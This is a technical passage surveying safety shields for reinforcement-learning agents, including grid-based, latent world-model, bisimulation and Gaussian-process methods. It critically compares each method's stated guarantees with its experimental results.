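A million clean runs support a safety probability of at least 99.9995% at 99% confidence, which is the paper's figure for the last three systems. The paper's figure for the ball is 99.9999%, but that would require about 5.3 million clean runs.

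A shield can pass testing even if its transition graph is incomplete, as happened with the 310,000-cell converter. With n = 2, the algorithm produced a shield that had no violations in a million runs. With n = 3, it found additional transitions, and the game no longer had a safe strategy from the start state. The n = 2 shield may have worked because the large cells exaggerated the danger elsewhere. A designer who gets a shield with a small n should increase n to check whether a shield still exists, even if there were no violations in testing.

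In all these systems, agents that trained under the shield performed better than agents that received it only after training. For the car, the average cost was 39% lower. Without a shield, penalties in the reward reduced violations but didn't reliably prevent them.

The paper on COSHY illustrates the whole process with the ball. A policy trained only to minimise hits never hit the ball, which stopped bouncing in all 10,000 test runs. COSHY then computed a shield with 1.43 million cells. An agent trained under this shield hit the ball about 34.6 times per run and had no violations in 10,000 runs.

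| Model | n | m | Cells | Computing time | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 3 | 1 | 1,430,000 | 218 seconds | 2,972 |
| Converter | 3 | 20 | 136,800 | 1,430 seconds | 571 |
| Random walk against the clock | 4 | 20 | 40,000 | 82 seconds | 60 |
| Water tank | 3 | 1 | 168 | 0.1 seconds | 24 |

The last column shows the effect of a second algorithm, which merges neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into larger rectangles. The merged shield allows the same actions but fits on a small embedded computer. None of the shields had a violation in 10,000 runs. The paper states that they are at least 99.47% safe with 99% confidence, but that figure corresponds to 1,000 runs without a violation. For 10,000 runs, it would be 99.947%.

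### Methods that err on the safe side

Reachability tools avoid missing transitions by computing a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state. Brorholt and colleagues compared their method with one such tool, JuliaReach, on the bouncing ball, using 3.6 million cells. JuliaReach took 41 hours, about 130 times as long as sampling with n = 4, but its shield is safe by construction for the model. The two shields were nearly the same, with JuliaReach's slightly stricter. With twice the time step, JuliaReach took more than 24 hours and marked the start state unsafe. The ball suits such tools because its equations are linear between bounces.

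Adding a margin around the sampled results takes less computation. Suppose the starting points are a distance d apart in one dimension, and the simulator never spreads two states further apart than L times their original distance. Every state in the cell is within d/2 of a starting point, so every possible next state is within L·d/2 of a simulated one. If the system has no randomness, recording all cells within that margin ensures that the graph includes every possible transition. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) adds such a margin to random samples to obtain a set that contains all reachable states with a stated probability.

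The number L is a Lipschitz constant, and a system with jumps may not have a finite one. Suppose two balls are falling at 10 metres per second, and one hits the ground just before the next decision and the other just after it. At the decision, the first is rising at about 9 metres per second while the second is still falling at 10. Their starting states can be arbitrarily close, so no finite L exists. The hopping robot has no finite L either, because a tiny change in its starting position determines whether it falls. Even for smooth systems, *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that tight constants are rarely available, and that constants estimated from data are generally not guaranteed to be large enough.

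*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a Lipschitz constant, but bounds the transition probabilities as well. It needs a valid Lipschitz constant L and a simulator that can start in chosen states. It builds an interval MDP by combining Clopper-Pearson intervals with a margin for the differences between states in the same cell. It then computes a policy and a lower bound on the probability that the policy meets the specification. The bound holds with a chosen confidence and comes from the model's worst case, so unlike the zero-violation bound it doesn't require a separate test of the finished policy. DARSY produces a policy instead of a shield, but robust shields are computed from the same kind of model. Hybrid systems like the ball violate its Lipschitz assumption.

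A related method, *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), is designed for systems with more dimensions. If the next values of several variables are independent given the current state and action, it stores a separate distribution for each variable. With four variables of ten values each, that takes 40 entries instead of 10,000. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) keeps two sets of next cells for each action: those the system can certainly reach and all those it might reach. COSHY has only an approximation of the first set, but a guaranteed shield needs the second.

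Some methods do not require smoothness. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes one that only needs to evaluate the next state and still gives a PAC guarantee. The zero-violation bound is an example of such a guarantee: if 1,000 new simulations from random points in a cell all end in recorded cells, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of the cell's states lead anywhere else. For the ball with 900,000 cells and two actions, this check would take 1.8 billion simulations, and far more if all the bounds had to hold at once. The bound also assumes that all states in a cell are equally likely. If the agent's route always crosses the same small part of the cell, it may reach the states that lead elsewhere every time.

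### Coordinates that follow the motion

Because the amount of computation depends strongly on the number of cells, a better choice of coordinates can help more than a faster computer. The 2024 study lays the grid over transformed variables. To find the next cells, the program converts each starting point back to the original variables, simulates one period and converts the result to the transformed variables. Brorholt and colleagues proved that a shield built from such a grid is safe if the computed transitions include every possible one. Sampling can miss transitions, so the shield may still allow unsafe actions.

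For the ball, they replaced the height with the mechanical energy per kilogram, 9.81p + v²/2, which stays constant in flight. The cell boundaries then follow the ball's path, so 650 cells are enough instead of 520,000, and the computing time fell from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. The second variable is velocity, which together with energy determines the height. When energy was paired with height instead, every cell came out unsafe, because those two values don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

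For a satellite that must avoid obstacles while circling a centre, polar coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the time from 161 seconds to 10. The researchers knew of no suitable conserved quantity for a pole balanced on a moving cart, so they ran the game for only three steps on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions, and measured the pole's rotation speed relative to this curve. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400.

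The larger cells also put the starting points further apart. In COSHY's version of the energy grid, a cell covers 1 metre per second of velocity, compared with 0.02 in the original grid, so sampling with the same n is much more likely to miss a narrow danger. A designer can increase n and still run fewer simulations. The energy grid has 1,300 cells, and with 33 starting points per dimension it needs about a ninth as many simulations as the original grid with three.

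## Checking actions with imagined rollouts in a neural world model

A grid works for a bouncing ball because two numbers describe its state. For a robot that sees through a camera, a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, far too many for a grid, and doesn't show how fast an obstacle is moving. A latent world model addresses both problems. It is a neural network that compresses the observations so far into a much smaller internal state, called the latent state, and predicts how each action changes it. A shield can use these predictions to simulate the future in what the literature calls imagined rollouts.

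### How the network learns to predict

Most early shields of this kind use the Dreamer family of reinforcement-learning agents. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes one of these agents, DreamerV3, whose latent state has two parts. The first, h, is a memory that the network updates from the previous latent state and the last action. The second, z, is random and represents whatever the memory cannot determine, such as which way another car has just turned.

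For every recorded step, the network makes two predictions of z, one from the memory h and the current image, and one from h alone. Training brings the two predictions closer together. It also teaches the network to reconstruct the image, the reward and the end of the episode from the latent state, so the latent state has to keep the information needed for this. Once the prediction from h alone is good enough, the network can continue without images. At each step it takes an action as input, updates h and draws a random z from that prediction. The agent learns its policy from these rollouts.

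A shield also needs a violation predictor, which estimates from the latent state whether the agent is violating the specification. It is trained on recorded steps labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The designer therefore doesn't have to know the states or the transition graph, but a person or program must be able to recognise a violation when it happens.

### Latent shielding

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, introduced latent shielding. Before each action, their shield does the following:

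1. Compute the current latent state from the latest image and the memory.
2. Start N rollouts with the proposed action and continue each for H steps with the agent's own policy, plus a little random noise.
3. Count the rollouts in which the predictor reports a violation at any step.
4. If their share exceeds the risk threshold, test the other actions in the same way and take one that passes. If none passes, act at random.

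Because an untrained predictor might label every state unsafe and stop exploration, He and colleagues phased the shield in. In one task it was off for the first ten episodes, then on in every third episode, then in every second, and always on after 30 episodes. Agents trained this way earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents with the shield on from the start.

The tests used two environments. In one, a grid world with image observations, the agent had to reach targets and avoid red squares. The grid was either fixed or newly generated for each episode, and the shield looked two steps ahead. In the other, a car with controls that sometimes stuck had to stop as close as possible to a cliff edge, and the shield looked six steps ahead. The comparison agents were one with no shield and one whose shield ran the real simulator instead of a learned model.

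Each cell gives the reward per test episode, the violations per test episode and the total violations during training, averaged over five training runs.

| Environment | No shield | Latent shield | Shield with the real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 13,148; 2.25; 2,306 | 15,067; 0.30; 1,262 | 12,468; 0; 0 |
| Generated grids | 6,825; 33.7; 15,309 | 8,084; 4.50; 14,018 | 1,938; 0; 0 |
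| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 10.76; 0; 90 | 8.57; 0; 58 | 10.50; 0; 24 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 6.63; 0.54; 158 | 8.10; 0.18; 92 | 7.10; 0.22; 80 |

The latent shield made the trained agents much safer in the grid worlds, but it protected them less during training. On generated grids, it reduced training violations by only 8%, well within the variation between runs. When the shield used the real simulator, there were none, so the remaining violations in the grid worlds come from the learned model and the way the shield samples it. He et al. acknowledge that latent shielding gives up the formal guarantee and that the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn what they are.

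### What the number of rollouts establishes

The share of bad rollouts is an estimate, and Hoeffding's inequality gives its largest sampling error at 95% confidence:

| Rollouts | Largest sampling error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.30 |
| 512 | 0.060 |
| 738 | 0.050 |
| 18,445 | 0.010 |

He et al. used 10 to 20 rollouts. For the cliff environment, they list 10 rollouts and a threshold of 0.15. With these settings, the shield intervenes only if at least two rollouts are unsafe, so an action whose risk in the world model is 0.3, twice the threshold, still passes about 15% of the time.

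With 738 rollouts, the estimate is within 0.05 of the risk in the world model, but the real risk may be very different. If the network assigns a crash a probability of 1% and the real probability is 20%, a million rollouts will produce an estimate very close to 1%. The network's errors don't average out, because every rollout uses the same network.

### Looking further ahead with a safety critic

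Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) developed the idea into a method called AMBS in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The shield runs 512 rollouts and accepts an action only if at least 99% of them are safe, so six bad rollouts are enough to reject it. The official limit is a 10% risk over 30 steps, and the difference of nine percentage points is a margin for errors. When AMBS rejects an action, it switches to a backup policy that the program trains in imagination to avoid violations, without regard to reward.

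Each rollout lasts only 15 steps because prediction errors build up. Beyond that, a safety critic network estimates the expected future cost from a latent state, assuming the agent keeps following its own policy. The critic learns by comparing its estimate for one state with the costs over the next few imagined steps plus its estimate for the state after them, so information about a distant danger spreads back to earlier states. Because the critic learns inside the world model, the model's errors carry over into its estimates.

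In the published settings, a violation has a cost of 10, which shrinks by 0.3% for each step of delay, so a violation at step 30 has a cost of about 9.17. The shield adds the critic's estimate at the end of a rollout to the rollout's predicted costs, and counts the rollout as safe if the total is below 9.17.

This rule can miss a large risk. Suppose every rollout ends in a state from which half of the possible continuations soon crash. A perfect critic would estimate a cost of about 5, so all 512 rollouts would count as safe. Based on the critic's estimate alone, a rollout counts as unsafe only if a crash is at least about 92% likely. Goodall and Belardinelli also train two critics and use the lower estimate to keep the shield from being too cautious, but this makes such misses more likely. A designer could avoid the problem by counting such a rollout as half a violation.

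### The guarantee and its conditions

Goodall and Belardinelli proved that the estimated risk is within ε of the real one, with probability at least 1 − δ, under two conditions. In every state, the total variation distance between the predicted and the real next-state distribution must be at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps. The number of rollouts must be at least

m = (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

This is four times the usual Hoeffding number, because the proof reserves half of ε for sampling error and half for model error.

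With their settings of ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the one-step error may be at most 0.003. Even this limit is slightly too loose, because by the bound derived earlier for whole runs, 30 steps with an error of 0.003 each can shift the risk by 0.086, which leaves little of ε for sampling error. A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024), extends the theorem to continuous states and also corrects the limit. It states the condition in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a different measure of how far apart two distributions are, and its limit ensures a total variation distance of at most 0.0015.

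For image observations, another theorem extends the bound from latent states to real ones, provided the latent state contains all the information that past observations and actions give about the real state. DreamerV3's training reduces the divergence between its two predictions of z, which is a reason to expect a small error but doesn't show that the error is below 0.0015.

The experiments did not check any of these accuracy conditions. They also used only 512 rollouts, whereas the theorem requires 1,309 for the δ of 0.01 listed in the 2024 paper. With 512, the confidence is only about 75%. This shortfall is probably a minor problem, because the shield rejects any action whose estimated risk is above 1%. An action with a 3% risk in the world model passes only about once in 500 checks.

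The theorem also doesn't cover the backup policy. When the shield rejects an action, the agent is safe only if the backup policy has learned to avoid the danger. Early in training it hasn't, and Goodall and Belardinelli note that there are few guarantees at that stage.

### Experiments with AMBS

In the 2023 study, agents trained on five Atari games for 10 million steps each. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine must not run out of oxygen, get hit or surface without a rescued diver. The table compares AMBS with plain DreamerV3 and with a version of DreamerV3 that adds an automatically adjusted penalty for violations.

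| Game | Violations, DreamerV3 | Violations, penalty | Violations, AMBS | Best score, DreamerV3 | Best score, penalty | Best score, AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 19,832 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,365 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 97,200 | 117,200 |
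| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 1,940 | 145,550 |

Compared with plain DreamerV3, the shield cut violations by 97% in Kung-Fu Master but by only 21% in Enduro, a car race. Rainbow, an older algorithm with neither a world model nor a shield, had just 108,000 violations in Enduro. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The choice of games partly explains the high scores, because an agent that stays alive has more time to score.

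The Enduro agent averaged one violation every 76 steps. If the violations were spread evenly, about a third of all 30-step periods would contain one, compared with the limit of 10%. Violations probably come in clusters, and the count includes the early part of training, so this doesn't disprove the guarantee, but it does show that an agent can be far from safe even with a large number of rollouts.

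The 2024 study used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the shortest path to a goal often crosses a hazard. Plain AMBS gave very uneven results there. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the two policies fight for control. The agent steers toward the hazard, the backup policy brakes, and the agent steers toward the hazard again. They therefore added information about violations to the agent's own training. The simplest version subtracts the expected cost of violations from the reward:

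| Task | Return, penalty without shield | Violations, penalty without shield | Return, AMBS with penalty | Violations, AMBS with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, hazards | 19.2 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 9,354 |
| Point robot, hazards and vases | 15.8 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 29,720 |
| Car, hazards | 11.2 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11,423 |

These are averages over five runs of 1 to 1.5 million frames. The shield prevented between 43% and 63% of the violations and slowed learning. In runs of 10 million frames, the simple penalty became unstable. Two versions that also weaken the reward signal from unsafe behaviour stayed stable and reached returns close to those of the unshielded agent.

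### How an imagined check goes wrong

**The training data contain too few violations.** DreamerV3 keeps the last million steps for training. A violation that happens once in 100,000 steps appears there about ten times, so training does little to improve the network's predictions of it. A shield that works makes this worse, because old violations drop out of the data and no new ones replace them. In He and colleagues' experiments, the agent with the simulator-based shield never entered a red square, and its world model predicted future images less well than the latent-shielded agent's did. They suggest that the missing violations may be one reason.

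**Errors grow with each imagined step.** After the first step, the network's input is its own previous prediction. By the bound for whole runs, an error of 1% at each step can shift the estimated risk by up to 26 percentage points over 30 steps.

**The violation predictor misses some violations.** Suppose an action has a 12% risk of a crash and the world model predicts the motion perfectly, but the predictor detects four out of five crashes. The estimate then converges to 9.6%, and a shield with a 10% threshold allows the action. The margin in AMBS helps because the predictor would have to miss more than nine out of ten crashes before the estimate fell below 1%.

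**The latent state omits the hazard.** Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that two situations can look the same for predicting reward but differ in safety. For example, a robot may lose track of an obstacle that has moved out of view. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) showed experimentally that controllers can become unsafe for this reason.

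**The agent exploits the model's mistakes.** Wang and colleagues also note that optimisation favours actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. AMBS trains the agent in the same network that the shield uses to check the agent's actions. If the network wrongly predicts that a shortcut is safe, the agent learns to take the shortcut and the shield approves it.

### Replacing rollouts with a learned safety value

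In 2025, several research groups moved the calculation from operation to training. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier that gives failed latent states a negative number, then uses imagined experience to learn a value for every latent state. The value reflects how close the agent will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from then on. During operation, the shield needs no rollouts and switches to the safest known policy when the value gets close to zero. The method can guard against failures that are hard to describe with equations, such as spilling a liquid.

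A later method, *AnySafe* (2025), lets the user supply an image during operation to specify what to avoid. The shield treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to the image exceeds a calibrated threshold.

The learned value still depends on the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found that such shields can miss even known kinds of failure, because the model's predictions are too optimistic in situations outside its training data. The paper proposes a shield that accounts for the model's uncertainty.

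*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a shield has to treat two real states alike if they share a latent state. When one of those states is safe and the other is unsafe, a shield calibrated to allow few failures also refuses safe actions. Of the three designs compared, a separate encoder trained for safety mixed up the fewest safe and unsafe states. Its shield refused the fewest safe actions and let the agent reach the most goals.

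### Checking whether the backup still works

AMBS simulates the agent taking the proposed action and then following its own policy. It may therefore reject an action even though the agent could still brake safely afterward. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the rollouts instead follow the backup policy after the proposed action, so the shield checks directly whether that policy can keep the agent safe. The result is close to the safety value defined at the beginning, except that the backup policy may not be the safest possible.

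RECREG also gives rejected actions a value of zero in the agent's training, so the agent stops proposing them. The specification may depend on history, for example "after picking up a diver, surface within 30 steps". In the neural version, the network has to learn to keep track of this history in its memory. On two such specifications for Seaquest, RECREG earned more reward than AMBS and the penalty method over five runs while keeping the violation rate low. For one of the specifications, even the unshielded agent had few violations, because playing well required the specified behaviour.

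RECREG limits the risk of a whole episode by dividing that risk among the steps. This works in small environments with known probabilities, where the program can calculate the risk exactly. In all four such environments that Goodall and Belardinelli tested, RECREG produced higher rewards than the violation budget from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, though in one the measured safety was 95.1% instead of the required 96%.

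Such small shares of risk are almost impossible to verify with rollouts. If an episode has 1,000 steps and a total risk limit of 5%, an equal share is 0.005% per step. The shield would need about 60,000 rollouts before every action to show with 95% confidence that the risk in the world model is that low, even if none of them contained a violation. The guarantee for the neural version again assumes that the world model is sufficiently accurate.

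### Measuring the error of whole predictions

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary geometry, rather than a violation predictor, to check for collisions. Its simulated vehicles park using images from above. For the collision check, one network converts the imagined latent states into positions and angles, and another marks the obstacles in the current image.

To allow for prediction errors, they compared predicted and real motion on 1,000 recorded trajectories not used for training. For each trajectory, they noted the largest error at any step, scaled so that different steps and coordinates were comparable. They then widened every new prediction by the 951st smallest of these errors. With this technique, called conformal prediction, the real motion of a new trajectory stays inside the widened path with a probability of at least 95%, if the trajectory comes from the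 same distribution as the recorded ones. Because the errors are measured over whole trajectories, the widening already accounts for how they build up from step to step.

The shield keeps the part of a plan after which the vehicle can still brake to a stop with the entire widened path clear of obstacles. A theorem gives a 95% guarantee for such a plan, checked every 0.2 seconds, provided that:

- the vehicle starts with a valid braking manoeuvre;
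- the geometric check never underestimates an obstacle;
- the vehicle carries out the plan without replanning;
- the chosen plan is statistically like the recorded trajectories.

The experiments depart from these conditions. The vehicle replanned every 0.2 seconds, and the network that marks the obstacles was not calibrated. The calibration data also came from recorded driving, whereas the planner chose each plan from hundreds of candidates, which may favour plans with unusually optimistic predictions.

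The method worked well in practice. The table compares it with a planner that uses a learned prediction of the distance to the nearest obstacle and penalises plans that seem to lead to a collision. Each number in the table comes from 96 episodes.

| Task | Parked successfully, learned distance | Unsafe, learned distance | Parked successfully, JEPA-Shield | Unsafe, JEPA-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
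| Car | 29.2% | 36.5% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Tractor with trailer | 35.4% | 41.7% | 82.3% | 0% |
| Car in a photorealistic scene | 57.3% | 12.5% | 99.0% | 0% |

Without the shield, the same planner was unsafe in 34.4% of the tractor episodes. With the shield but without the widened paths, some episodes in the first two tasks were unsafe again, and fewer vehicles parked successfully in each of the three tasks. The widening matters most for the trailer, because a small error in the angle between tractor and trailer moves the trailer's far end a long way.

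The 288 episodes without a violation give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the risk per episode, averaged over the three tasks. For any single task, with 96 episodes, the bound is about 3%.

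## Bounding the difference between a learned continuous or latent model and the real system

The 95% guarantee for the parking vehicles applies only to plans that resemble the recorded trajectories. A shield needs a guarantee that covers every state the agent might reach, including rare ones, under any policy it might learn, because the shield rates actions in all of these states. In a finite MDP, visit counts and confidence intervals bound the model's error in each state separately. A continuous system almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the model's error has to be bounded another way.

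### Bisimulation distance

Two states are bisimilar, and can be merged, if they have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving into each group of states. The states of a learned model almost never match real states exactly. A bisimulation distance measures how far they are from matching.

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) uses a version of this distance for a fixed policy. Two states with different labels have a distance of 1. If the labels match, the distance is a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, times the smallest total movement of probability that turns one state's distribution over next states into the other's. Each movement is measured as the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two next states. The definition is recursive, like the one for safety values, and has exactly one solution.

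Suppose a robot crashes at the next step with probability 0.1 from position A and 0.3 from position B, and otherwise reaches the same parking spot. Turning one distribution into the other means moving a probability of 0.2 between "parked" and "crashed", which are a distance of 1 apart. With γ = 0.99, the distance between A and B is 0.99 · 0.2 = 0.198. This distance is an upper bound on how much the discounted probability of crashing can differ between the two states, where a crash after t steps counts as γ^t. In this example, the difference equals the bound.

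If every real state were close to its counterpart in the model, a finding of safety in the model would be evidence about the real system. Nobody can compute the distances between real states and their counterparts directly for an unknown continuous system, but the model's prediction errors give an upper bound on the average distance.

### From prediction errors to a bound on risk

Delgrange and colleagues train a network, the encoder φ, to turn each real state into a short string of bits. The latent model is an MDP over these strings, small enough for a probabilistic model checker to analyze. The encoder copies the safety labels into the string, so the model cannot represent a crash as a safe state. A policy for the latent model can also act in the real system, because the encoder translates each real state into a latent one and a second network translates the policy's actions back.

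They run this policy in the real system and measure two losses:

- The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real and the predicted reward.
- The transition loss L_P is the average total variation distance between the real distribution of the next bit string and the predicted one.

Write Q(s, a) for the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking action a in state s, and Q̄ for the same quantity in the latent model. Then

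average over visited (s, a) of |Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a)| ≤ γ · L_P / (1 − γ)

The average covers the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run. A similar bound for expected rewards also includes L_R.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) has the same role as the number of steps in the bound for whole runs. The table shows its effect for a transition loss of 0.001.

| γ | Bound for L_P = 0.001 | Weight of a crash 100 steps ahead | L_P needed for a bound of 0.05 |
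|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.00003 | 0.0056 |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.37 | 0.00051 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.00005 |

A low discount factor tightens the bound only by giving distant crashes almost no weight in the risk, so a designer who needs to look 100 steps ahead cannot use γ = 0.9.

### Estimating the transition loss

Measuring L_P directly would require many next states from the same starting state, and an ordinary run supplies only one. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate a larger quantity. At each step, they take the probability that the model had given to the bit string that actually came next, subtract it from 1, and average the results. With confidence 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of its true value after

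T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 22,000 steps. But the bound multiplies this error by 99 if γ is 0.99, so a useful result needs an ε of about 0.0005, or 8.8 million steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples. Consecutive steps of a run are not independent, so the real requirement is probably higher.

The larger quantity has another drawback, which more data cannot fix. Suppose an action leads to one of two bit strings with equal probability, and the model predicts this perfectly. The true transition loss is zero, but the model assigns the actual next string a probability of only 0.5 each time, so the estimate converges to 0.5, and the bound for γ = 0.99 is 49.5. For a perfect model of a robot that slips in only 10% of its steps, the estimate is still 0.18. The method can therefore produce a useful bound only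 if the next bit string is almost always predictable.

### Wasserstein auto-encoded MDPs

The 2021 method trains on substitutes for the two losses, and its encoder can collapse, mapping nearly all real states to one or two bit strings. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) puts the losses themselves into the training objective. A further term keeps the states that the latent policy visits in the model close to those that the original policy visits in the real system. The new method avoided the collapse and trained up to ten times faster. The latent policies earned rewards close to those of the original policies, and sometimes higher.

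The experiments used five standard control tasks and γ = 0.99. The fourth column below inserts the published transition losses into the inequality.

| Task | Latent states | Estimated L_P | Bound on the average error in risk | Failure probability in the model, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
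| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

The error in a probability can't exceed 1, and none of these bounds is below 1, so they don't limit the real risk. For the lunar lander, the bound would fall below 1 only with a γ below 0.88, which corresponds to looking about nine steps ahead. The models may be much better than the bounds suggest, because the estimate counts unpredictability as error. But the theorem doesn't support the low failure probabilities, and the only evidence for them is the policies' good performance in the real environment.

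### Why an average can miss the dangerous state

Even a tight bound of this kind would not be enough for a shield. Suppose a robot visits a ledge once in 10,000 steps. The model gives a 0.001 probability of falling if the robot turns there, but the real probability is 0.5. The model is exact everywhere else. The transition loss is then 0.499/10,000, or about 0.00005, and for γ = 0.99 the average error in risk is at most 0.005. A shield with a risk threshold of 0.05 would still allow the turn.

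Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for individual states. If two real states share a bit string, their risks differ by at most the average bound times the sum of 1/f for the two states, where f is the share of steps the policy spends in each. With an average bound of 0.005 and two states that the robot visits once every 10,000 steps each, this is 0.005 · 20,000, or about 100. In a continuous system, f is usually zero for any single state, which makes the bound infinite.

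The losses also apply to only one policy. If the agent learns a new route that crosses the ledge once in 100 steps, the same model has a transition loss of 0.005, and the bound rises to 0.49. A shield must also rate actions that the current policy never takes, and these contribute nothing to the average loss. Losses that covered every state and action would solve both problems, but Delgrange and colleagues think they are often infeasible to measure. A designer can still use the method for its intended purpose, verifying a finished policy, as long as the policy is the latent one and doesn't change afterward.

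High average reward can hide rare failures even when the dynamics are known. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) computed the states that decision-tree policies for cart-pole could reach. It could not prove any of the policies with near-maximum reward safe for the full 200 steps, and for one of them the proof covered only 27 steps. The method overestimates the set of reachable states, so some of these policies may be safe for longer than it could prove.

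They then traced each apparent failure several steps back and started half of the new training episodes from there. This raised the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. If a simulator can start in any state, a designer could measure the transition loss the same way, by starting near known dangers instead of waiting for the policy to reach them.

### Gaussian processes with a backup controller

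*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that uses one Gaussian process for each state variable to predict how that variable changes in the next step. Each prediction comes with a variance that measures its uncertainty in the current state. The variance is small near recorded data and grows with distance from them.

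The designer supplies a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while this controller is in charge. Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. Predict the state after the agent's action, then after each of N further steps under the backup controller.
2. Draw an ellipsoid around each prediction, large enough to contain the real state with probability 1 − ε_t.
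3. Allow the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise, use the backup controller.

If the checks are correct, the system stays safe for a whole run with probability at least 1 minus the sum of all the ε_t. The proof goes step by step, starting with the system in the invariant set. Whenever the shield rejects an action, an earlier check has already shown that the backup controller can return the system to that set. If ε_t is 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps, the probability of staying safe is at least 90%. For runs without a time limit, the ε_t must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

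This guarantee meets both of a shield's needs. It holds for any policy, because the check makes no assumption about how the agent chose its action, and the variance applies to the current state instead of an average. In return, it depends on these assumptions:

- The dynamics are smooth, the disturbances have known limits, and the sensor noise has a known variance.
- The Gaussian processes are calibrated, meaning that the real next state is always within a certain multiple of the predicted uncertainty.
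- The predictions stay approximately normally distributed over all N steps.
- The invariant set is correct.

Calibration is the hardest of these to justify. The theory behind it requires a limit on how irregular the unknown dynamics can be, and the data don't provide one. Goodall and Belardinelli cite a 2017 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues here. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) lists that paper as an example of work whose safety proofs rely on idealised assumptions that do not hold in practice.

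The invariant set also requires knowledge of the dynamics. For a simulated hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup controller from the simulator's equations of motion, linearised around one position.

The size of the ellipsoids is also wrong for the stated guarantee. With predicted mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the ellipsoid contains every state x for which

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ z²

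Goodall and Belardinelli take z from the single-variable normal distribution, which gives 3.72 for ε_t = 0.0001. With four state variables, this ellipsoid contains only 99.2% of the distribution instead of 99.99%, which would need a z of 4.85. With the hopping robot's 11 variables, it contains only about 76%. The real risk is smaller than these figures suggest, because the probability of crossing any one flat side of the safe region is still at most 0.0001. But the probabilities for several sides and N steps add up, so the stated bound doesn't follow. A designer can fix this by taking z² from the chi-squared distribution and dividing ε_t among the predicted steps.

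They checked the normality assumption with 5,000 simulated paths per task. In one obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of the 21 predicted steps failed the test. The deviations were small, but the guarantee depends on the most extreme 1 in 10,000 outcomes. A sample of 5,000 paths contains an average of only 0.5 such outcomes.

### How the Gaussian-process shield performed

At the end of training, the shielded agents had a measured safety of 100% in all ten tasks, averaged over five training runs. The table compares their returns with those of two other methods, DMPS and CPO. DMPS is a shield that knows the exact dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances. It also had a measured safety of 100%. CPO is a learning algorithm that limits violations only on average.

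| Task | Return, Gaussian-process shield | Return, DMPS | Return, CPO | Measured safety, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 100% |
| Cart-pole, moving at a set speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
| Mountain car with a wall | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Robot with an obstacle in its way | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

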